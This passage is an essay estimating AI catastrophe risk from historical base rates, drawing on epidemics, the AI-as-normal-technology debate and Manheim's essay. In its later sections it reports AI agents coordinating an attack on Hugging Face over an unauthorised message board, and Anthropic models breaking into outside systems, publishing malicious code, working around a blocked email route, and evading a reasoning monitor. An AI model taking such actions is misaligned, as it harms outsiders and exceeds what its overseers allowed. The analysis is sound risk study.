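Tom Davidson examined a close relative of the formula, Laplace's rule, in a 2021 report on AI timelines for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary non-catastrophe to the count, so the expected rate is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is also 50% before any trials. Davidson found severe problems with using the rule to predict when AI would match human abilities. He proposed a wider family of rules in which the forecaster chooses the chance for the first trial, using common sense and relevant reference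 classes.

The next table applies this idea to the 24 technologies. The last row uses an invented prior, equivalent to half a catastrophe in 50 imaginary technologies, so its estimate starts at 1% instead of 50%.

| Rule | Before any cases | None in 24 | One in 24 | Two in 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 50% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Laplace | 50% | 3.8% | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Half a catastrophe in 50 | 1% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

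Counting the epidemics raises the estimate under every rule, but the size of the rise depends on the rule. One catastrophe triples the Jeffreys estimate and doubles Laplace's. The tripling is therefore partly a result of the half-catastrophe built into the Jeffreys prior. The rise in percentage points varies a little less between the first two rows, at about four points per catastrophe. It is much smaller in the third row because the 50 imaginary technologies outweigh the 24 real ones.

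### Mass mortality and extinction

Humanity survived the epidemics, so the count for extinction is 0 in 24 however one classifies them. The Jeffreys formula gives 2%, which comes entirely from the half-catastrophe the formula adds to the observed count.

A record without extinctions is also weak evidence of low risk, because any surviving forecaster will have one. If 100 worlds each develop 24 technologies, and every technology carries a 5% risk of extinction, about 29 worlds survive. If the risk is 0.1%, about 98 survive. Forecasters in the surviving worlds have the same record in both cases, with no extinctions from 24 technologies. People disagree about how far to correct for this, but the problem is much smaller for mass mortality, because most people would survive to record a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

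To convert a mass-mortality rate into an extinction rate, a forecaster must assume how often a catastrophe that kills at least 1% of people kills everyone. The forecaster could extrapolate from *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, where Steinhardt found that frequency is roughly inversely proportional to severity. If that pattern held up to extinction, events that killed everyone would be a hundredth as common as events that killed at least 1%. A mass-mortality rate of 6% per technology would then imply an extinction rate of 0.06%, and a rate of 10% would imply 0.1%.

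Steinhardt doesn't extend the pattern to extinction, and there is good reason for caution, since it describes 17 events, the deadliest of which killed about 27% of humanity. It also predicts more events that killed less than 1% of humanity than he finds. He suggests that small events may be underreported, or that the true pattern may be log-normal. In that case, the largest catastrophes would be rarer than a simple proportion implies.

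For epidemics in particular, a hundredth is probably too high. A disease that kills most of its victims tends to run out of people to infect. Steinhardt notes that pathogens are more likely to wipe out a species if they can survive for a long time between victims or live in a second species that they don't kill. Smallpox and measles came to infect only people, and many people survived them even in the Americas.

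AI might not follow that pattern. Freitas-Groff argues that it is hard to kill every human by accident, and that something pursuing a goal would be more likely to do it. A person who finds this convincing could assume that one mass-mortality catastrophe in ten would end in extinction, which turns a 6% chance of such a catastrophe into a 0.6% chance of extinction. The one-in-ten figure would come from a view about AI, though, since the history of epidemics provides no evidence for it.

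The direct count gives an extinction rate of 2%, while the mass-mortality count with Steinhardt's pattern gives 0.06%, about 30 times less. A forecaster who counts the epidemics can therefore end up with a lower estimate of extinction than if she had ignored them, provided that counting them leads her to replace the direct count with a severity pattern. If she would have used the severity pattern anyway, counting the epidemics raises her estimate from 0.02% with a clean record to 0.06%.

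### How long a technology has to do harm

Most arguments about AI concern the next few decades, so a rate based on all of history isn't quite what a forecaster needs. A fifty-year window, like one of Freitas-Groff's, removes the domestication of animals from the count, because people had kept cattle for about seven thousand years before measles could have become a human disease.

Ocean shipping is a closer case. Smallpox reached Hispaniola about 26 years after Columbus's first crossing in 1492, and Mexico two years after that, so both outbreaks fall within a fifty-year window. The first cocoliztli epidemic, in 1545, falls just outside it, and most of the century-long depopulation also came later. The window therefore leaves one catastrophe in 24 if the threshold is the death of 1% of humanity within a decade and Mexico's population was large, and none if the threshold is 10%.

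The start of the fifty years also matters. The economists date the three-masted ship no more precisely than the 15th century. If the period starts when shipbuilders developed the ship, and that was before about 1468, even the first smallpox epidemic falls outside it. The period could arguably start at the first crossing instead, because the danger to the Americas began then. But the same rule would have to apply to the other 23 technologies, and it is hard to say when each first became capable of causing a catastrophe.

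A forecaster could instead count years. The ages of all 24 technologies add up to very roughly 53,000 years, more than half of which come from domesticating plants and animals and from smelting. The Jeffreys formula for events over time adds 0.5 to the number of catastrophes and divides by the number of years. One catastrophe gives 1.5 ÷ 53,000 a year, or about 0.14% over fifty years, which is far below the 6% per technology calculated from the same history.

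The annual figure assumes that a technology is equally dangerous in every year of its existence, but the danger from ships changed over time. Ships had been crossing the Atlantic for only 28 years when smallpox struck Mexico, and by the nineteenth century vaccination had made another epidemic on that scale less likely. An annual rate averaged over thousands of years is therefore probably too low for a new technology. But the rate for a technology's whole history is probably too high for any particular fifty years, since some of the harm may take centuries to appear.

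Calendar time may also be the wrong measure. In the online discussion of Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one participant points out that Laplace's rule gives very different results depending on whether a trial lasts a day, a year or thirty years. Steinhardt considers measuring by economic growth instead. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous nineteen centuries, so by that measure a modern decade counts for far more than a medieval one. If that measure were right, he would expect many more catastrophes per decade now. He doesn't see them in his data so far, though he thinks the question needs more work.

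### Counting only recent technologies

Someone who thinks ancient cases are irrelevant could start the list at about 1750, with the steam engine. This removes ten technologies, including livestock and the sailing ship, and leaves 14, none of which counts as having caused a catastrophe. The formula then gives 0.5 ÷ 15, or 3.3%, with a 95% range of 0 to 16.2%.

That is lower than the 6% estimate for one catastrophe in 24 cases, but higher than the 2% for none in 24. Removing the two awkward cases also removes eight that caused no comparable harm in this count, such as writing and the water wheel. A defender of the no-catastrophe argument can exclude the American epidemics this way, but the shorter list is less reassuring than a clean record of 24.

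Other cut-off dates raise the estimate. The next table attributes the American epidemics to the sailing ship alone. Its last column also attributes the 1918 influenza to the iron steamship, on the view that the pandemic would have killed far fewer people without fast sea travel.

| Technologies counted | Number | American epidemics only | With the 1918 influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 6% | 10% |
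| Since 1400 | 16 | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| Since 1750 | 14 | 3.3% | 10% |

Starting at 1400 gives the highest figures because it keeps the sailing ship and drops eight older technologies. The difference between 8.8% and 3.3% depends on whether the ship and printing are on the list. Better records of deaths might independently justify a late cut-off, but the records of the 1918 pandemic are much better than those from sixteenth-century Mexico, and including that pandemic brings the estimate for recent technologies back to 10%.

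Because influenza could also have spread overland, a forecaster might give the pandemic only a 50% chance of belonging in the count. She would then count it as half a catastrophe and get an estimate of 1 ÷ 15, or 6.7%.

### Which versions of the argument change

The claim these epidemics weaken most is that no general-purpose technology has ever caused a mass-mortality catastrophe. Under the but-for rule and a threshold of 1% of humanity dying within a decade, that claim is probably false if Mexico had a large population, and unproven if the size of its population can't be determined. A forecaster who relied on the claim should raise their estimate from about 2% to about 6% per technology.

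How much this changes her final estimate depends on her other evidence. Freitas-Groff treats a reference class as a starting point and favours adjusting it by the odds ratio that further arguments imply. Suppose she has evidence about AI that is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. That evidence would raise a starting estimate of 2% to about 9%, and one of 6% to about 24%. The factor of five is invented, and both starting rates still cover a technology's whole history. The correction therefore changes the estimate by more percentage points for someone with strong reasons to worry about AI than for someone with none.

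Counting these epidemics as effects of technology weakens Steinhardt's use of past technologies as a reason to lower the estimate for AI. It doesn't increase the overall frequency of catastrophes, because his figure of 2% a year already includes smallpox in Mexico.

Counting these epidemics does not affect the extinction version of the argument, because its count stays the same. The version about events that kill 10% of humanity within a decade is also unaffected, at least by the American epidemics. The formula still gives 2% in both cases, so a forecaster who says the rate is practically zero needs another argument, such as humanity's long survival or a much lower prior.

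Versions of the base-rate argument limited to technologies after 1750 also exclude these epidemics, but they still have to account for the 1918 influenza. Tyler Cowen's argument for agnosticism doesn't depend on a count, and if anything, smallpox in Mexico supports it.

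## What these cases can and cannot say about AI

Applying the rate of 6% per technology to AI assumes that AI is about as dangerous as the average of the 24 technologies on the economists' list. More specific knowledge about AI is a reason to adjust that figure. The epidemics can help show whether to raise or lower it, because some of the conditions that made them so deadly have counterparts in AI and others don't.

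### What drives catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, who catalogued the deadliest events in history, also asked what they had in common. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* he looked at extinctions of other species as well as mass deaths of people, and found three main kinds of cause:

- natural events on a regional or global scale, such as changes in climate;
- new, highly adapted organisms that copy themselves, such as pathogens and invasive species;
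- coordinated groups of people seeking resources, land or power.

His explanation is that a cause must either start out global or have a way to become global, and that copying and coordination are two such ways. The depopulation of the Americas involved both. Smallpox multiplied in each town it reached, and organised invaders took the land and labour of many who survived.

Steinhardt thinks AI resembles both the organisms and the organised groups. Software can copy itself and train on new data quickly, and people have had no chance to adapt to it. Humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150, he writes, but developers could train AI systems to cooperate in groups of any size if they solve some hard technical problems. He also expects benefits, since AI could help researchers prevent famine and could calm politics by making people richer. But almost none of the many technologies with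 similar benefits copy themselves, adapt and coordinate.

Coordination has become less hypothetical since he wrote that. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that roughly 700 attacked the company directly. Despite their number, the agents had the narrow aim of getting past a hacking test.

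The comparison with self-copying organisms is weaker. A virus copies itself using the cells of the person it infects, while a copy of a large AI model needs expensive computers that somebody owns and can switch off. On the other hand, measles dies out when it runs out of people to infect. Steinhardt makes a similar point about predators, whose numbers usually collapse when their prey becomes rare. Human hunters, however, could wipe out one species because they lived on many others.

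Unlike a disease, a self-copying AI wouldn't slow down for lack of people to infect. But AI does need people to run power stations and replace broken machines. As long as it does, estimates based on the epidemics probably overstate how far a self-copying AI could spread. They would understate it if AI systems could maintain their own hardware.

### Side effects, bystanders and unequal power

The people who brought smallpox to Mexico didn't mean to infect anyone, and AI also has effects that its makers don't want or expect. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls unpredictable social effects a hallmark of powerful technologies, from cars to social media. Its AI examples include the popularity of chatbot companions and "AI psychosis", which it links to chatbots that flatter their users. It also notes that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

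AI's side effects would probably be less deadly than these epidemics. Smallpox could kill a third of a population without anyone making a further decision, whereas a chatbot's unplanned effects mostly depend on what people do after reading its answers.

Most people who died in the epidemics in the Americas had never owned a cow or boarded an ocean-going ship. AI can also harm people who never adopted it, since a hospital that uses no AI can still lose its records to an attacker who uses it. The old cases seem a fair guide to this risk, and they are a reason to doubt that people who distrust a technology can stay safe by not using it.

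People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, often compare humanity with the Aztecs and Incas. Hernán Cortés had a small force but gained allies among peoples the Aztecs had conquered. Francisco Pizarro, with a few hundred men, captured the Inca emperor and exploited a civil war. On this view, a modest lead in planning and coordination let a few people take control of millions, and AI could have a much larger lead.

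Smallpox struck both empires before they fell, and the British colonisation of Australia, another common example, began at about the time smallpox arrived there. Because disease helped the invaders, these conquests give an exaggerated picture of what better planning could achieve by itself. They would be a closer guide to an AI that was also helped by something like smallpox, such as an engineered pathogen.

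Extinctions of other species suggest that the speed of contact matters too. Steinhardt notes that the extinctions of large mammals between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago were least severe in Africa, where the animals had evolved alongside people. They were far worse in the Americas and Australia, where skilled hunters arrived among animals with no defences against them. If AI gains its advantages gradually, people will have more time to adapt than the Aztecs did, and estimates based on the conquests will overstate the risk. The conquests would be more relevant if AI gained a sudden lead.

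### Knowledge, delay and goals

Nobody in the sixteenth century knew what caused smallpox, so nobody could plan a defence against it. Researchers are looking for AI's dangers in advance, and developers can respond within weeks. By late August 2026, OpenAI had slowed development of its most advanced models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). This ability to anticipate dangers and respond to them is probably the best reason to think the old cases overstate the risk. But knowledge doesn't guarantee control, since doctors had germ theory in 1918 and most attempts to keep influenza out by quarantine still failed.

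Measles became a human disease only thousands of years after people domesticated cattle, so the livestock case overstates the risk from AI over the next few decades. However, new AI models appear every few months. If one turned out to be dangerous, governments would have much less time to react than they had when steamships were shortening voyages, so the old cases understate the risk in that respect.

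A virus also has no goals, so it can't look for a gap in a quarantine. An AI system may search for another route when something blocks the first, so a badly directed one could do more harm than the epidemics suggest. But goals might also make an AI easier to stop than a virus, because a system that responds to instructions may abandon a plan when someone tells it to.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

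In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will act as an independent power. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as a tool that people can keep under control. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for slow change by separating the invention of AI methods from turning them into products, and from people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while the later steps remain slow. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as scoring criminal defendants for risk, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old.

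One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

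Organisations also change slowly when safety isn't an issue. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, when factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and describe an early stage of adoption.

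Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving every action it takes. Operators can audit a system before using it, monitor it as it runs, limit its access to what the task requires and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect developers to build a model that nobody can misuse, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They would put the main defences elsewhere, for instance in email filters and web browsers.

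"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. The paper argues that nobody would give a system control over important decisions until it had performed reliably in less important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

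They also argue that AI risk has no useful reference class, so estimates of its probability are little more than personal judgements. They use electricity and computers to predict how fast AI will spread, but not to estimate its risk, so defenders of the no-catastrophe argument can't claim their support. By the same reasoning, counting smallpox among the effects of ships wouldn't produce a meaningful probability for AI either.

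The sailing ship illustrates why slow adoption is not enough for safety. A small number of early users brought smallpox to Mexico only 28 years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, and it killed people who had not adopted ocean shipping.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar limit in AI's case. The journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI was normal. He agreed with them about jobs but was more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that slow adoption was never their reason for optimism about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm.

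Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the early internet, people responded by paying researchers to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and installing fixes faster, not by restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this took time, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also think that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks now and that governments have done too little about it, so their optimism depends partly on defences that nobody has built yet.

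AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their whole approach. The group, which forecasts AI progress, expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overturn any present judgement about what it can't do. If that happens, the speed at which factories adopted electric motors will be a poor guide.

### An argument that accepts the comparison

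David Manheim agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI resembles earlier technological revolutions, but he doesn't find this comforting. In his 2026 essay, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, he says that farming did harm for about ten thousand years and early industry for roughly a century, though he accepts that both eventually brought large benefits.

Manheim makes exceptions for vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration, which helped people almost from the start, but he thinks technologies that change production or coordination tend to strengthen those who already hold power before they help anyone else. He suggests that AI's harmful period could be much shorter than industry's but might include biological weapons or nuclear war. Even if superintelligence has led to a reasonably good future by 2040, he puts the odds at two to one that people will widely agree AI did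 more harm than good for some period.

His explanation in terms of power fits the Spanish use of ships fairly well. The prediction of a shorter harmful period is much weaker, since it extends a trend with only two data points.

Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- One argued that totals matter as well as averages. More people were probably well off in 1000 CE than had been alive at all in 10,000 BCE. Manheim answered that this would be little comfort to people who are alive now and face worse lives.
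- Another thought farming had been worth it for ordinary families because more of their children survived. Manheim disputed this and said that farmers ate less and worse food. The commenter later withdrew the objection and conceded that farming had been bad for individuals.
- A third suggested that modern institutions might handle AI better, much as Norway managed its oil wealth without the conflict and corruption that oil has brought elsewhere. Manheim said oil was a smaller part of Norway's economy, but agreed that institutions matter and that regulation had reduced the harms of industry.
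- A fourth pointed out that electricity and telecommunications had spread with far fewer bad effects. Manheim replied that electrification, considered apart from information technology, was a much smaller revolution.

The objection about institutions is the most relevant to AI, because it identifies something that has changed since the first farmers.

### What the oceans used to prevent

In 1520 no epidemic could strike the whole world at once. Measles took decades to become established in the Americas and centuries to reach Fiji. But a company can release an AI system in most countries on the same day. If distance limited the damage from earlier epidemics, they should understate how large a single AI disaster could be.

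To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the world has ten regions with equal populations. In a given century, each has a 10% chance of producing an epidemic that kills a fifth of the people in every region it reaches.

| | Epidemics stay in one region | Epidemics reach all ten regions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of humanity killed by one epidemic | 2% | 20% |
| Epidemics needed to kill at least a tenth of humanity | 5 | 1 |
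| Chance of this within the century | 0.16% | 65% |

The last figure is the chance that at least one of the ten regions produces an epidemic (1 − 0.9^10). Connecting the regions makes a very large catastrophe about 400 times as likely, even though epidemics start no more often.

The model also leaves out a harm of isolation. Because the oceans kept measles out of the Americas, people there had no immunity to it and were vulnerable to a virgin-soil epidemic. In a connected world, a new danger reaches people everywhere sooner, but they can also share warnings and remedies sooner.

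AI's reach is also less uniform than in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people don't immediately use a product once it is available, because they need time to change how they work. If the harm came from relying on AI, as when a hospital acts on an AI's bad advice, slow adoption would limit it much as distance limited epidemics. Slow adoption would offer little protection from an attacker using AI, who needs only a connection to the victim's computers.

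Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if many products depend on the same model, one flaw could expose all of them. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws, much as a disease spreads through a population in which nobody is immune.

People can create barriers on purpose, as American Samoa did when it quarantined ships in 1918. The closest equivalent for AI might be withholding the most capable models from the public. Kapoor and Narayanan think this would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind. Distance protected Fiji for far longer. The old cases therefore probably understate how large a disaster AI could cause at once.

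### From base rates to direct evidence

A base rate matters less once there is direct evidence about the case at hand, as when an insurer has inspected a house's wiring. Counting the epidemics roughly triples the estimated odds of a catastrophe, from 1:49 to about 1:16. If evidence about AI itself shifts the odds by more than a factor of three in either direction, it changes the estimate more than counting the epidemics does.

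Some of this evidence comes from accidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Researchers then reran parts of three cases, sometimes changing the evidence available to the model.

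| Model | What it did | What the reruns found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code in a public library of Python software, from which 15 systems installed it | It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real | It usually continued the attack |
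| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | It attacked much less often when there were clues that it had no permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic changed its view after the fuller study, concluding that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they kept pursuing the task even when this could harm others.

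Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It needed an email address to publish its code, and first tried to pay for a phone number to register one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that the software library hadn't blocked, a change of plan that a virus can't make.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove reliable before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The incidents are a problem for this argument because the models reached outside systems that nobody had trusted them with. But the response to the incidents partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in monitoring and redesign. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

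Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic also couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

These findings should raise a forecaster's estimate somewhat, but it is hard to say how much. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. The incidents are good evidence that a capable model can harm outsiders while pursuing a narrow aim, but much weaker evidence that such harm could grow into mass death.

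Converting the four cases into a rate would bring back the problem of choosing a reference class. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly small number, because most of those runs probably gave the model no similar opportunity to do harm.

Direct evidence can also lower an estimate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", an argument that also covered some future models. Less than a year later, Anthropic was investigating break-ins by newer models, and its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment that serious. Evidence about particular models can therefore go out of date within months.

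Much of this evidence also comes from the companies that build the models, and those companies have an interest in how it looks. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.
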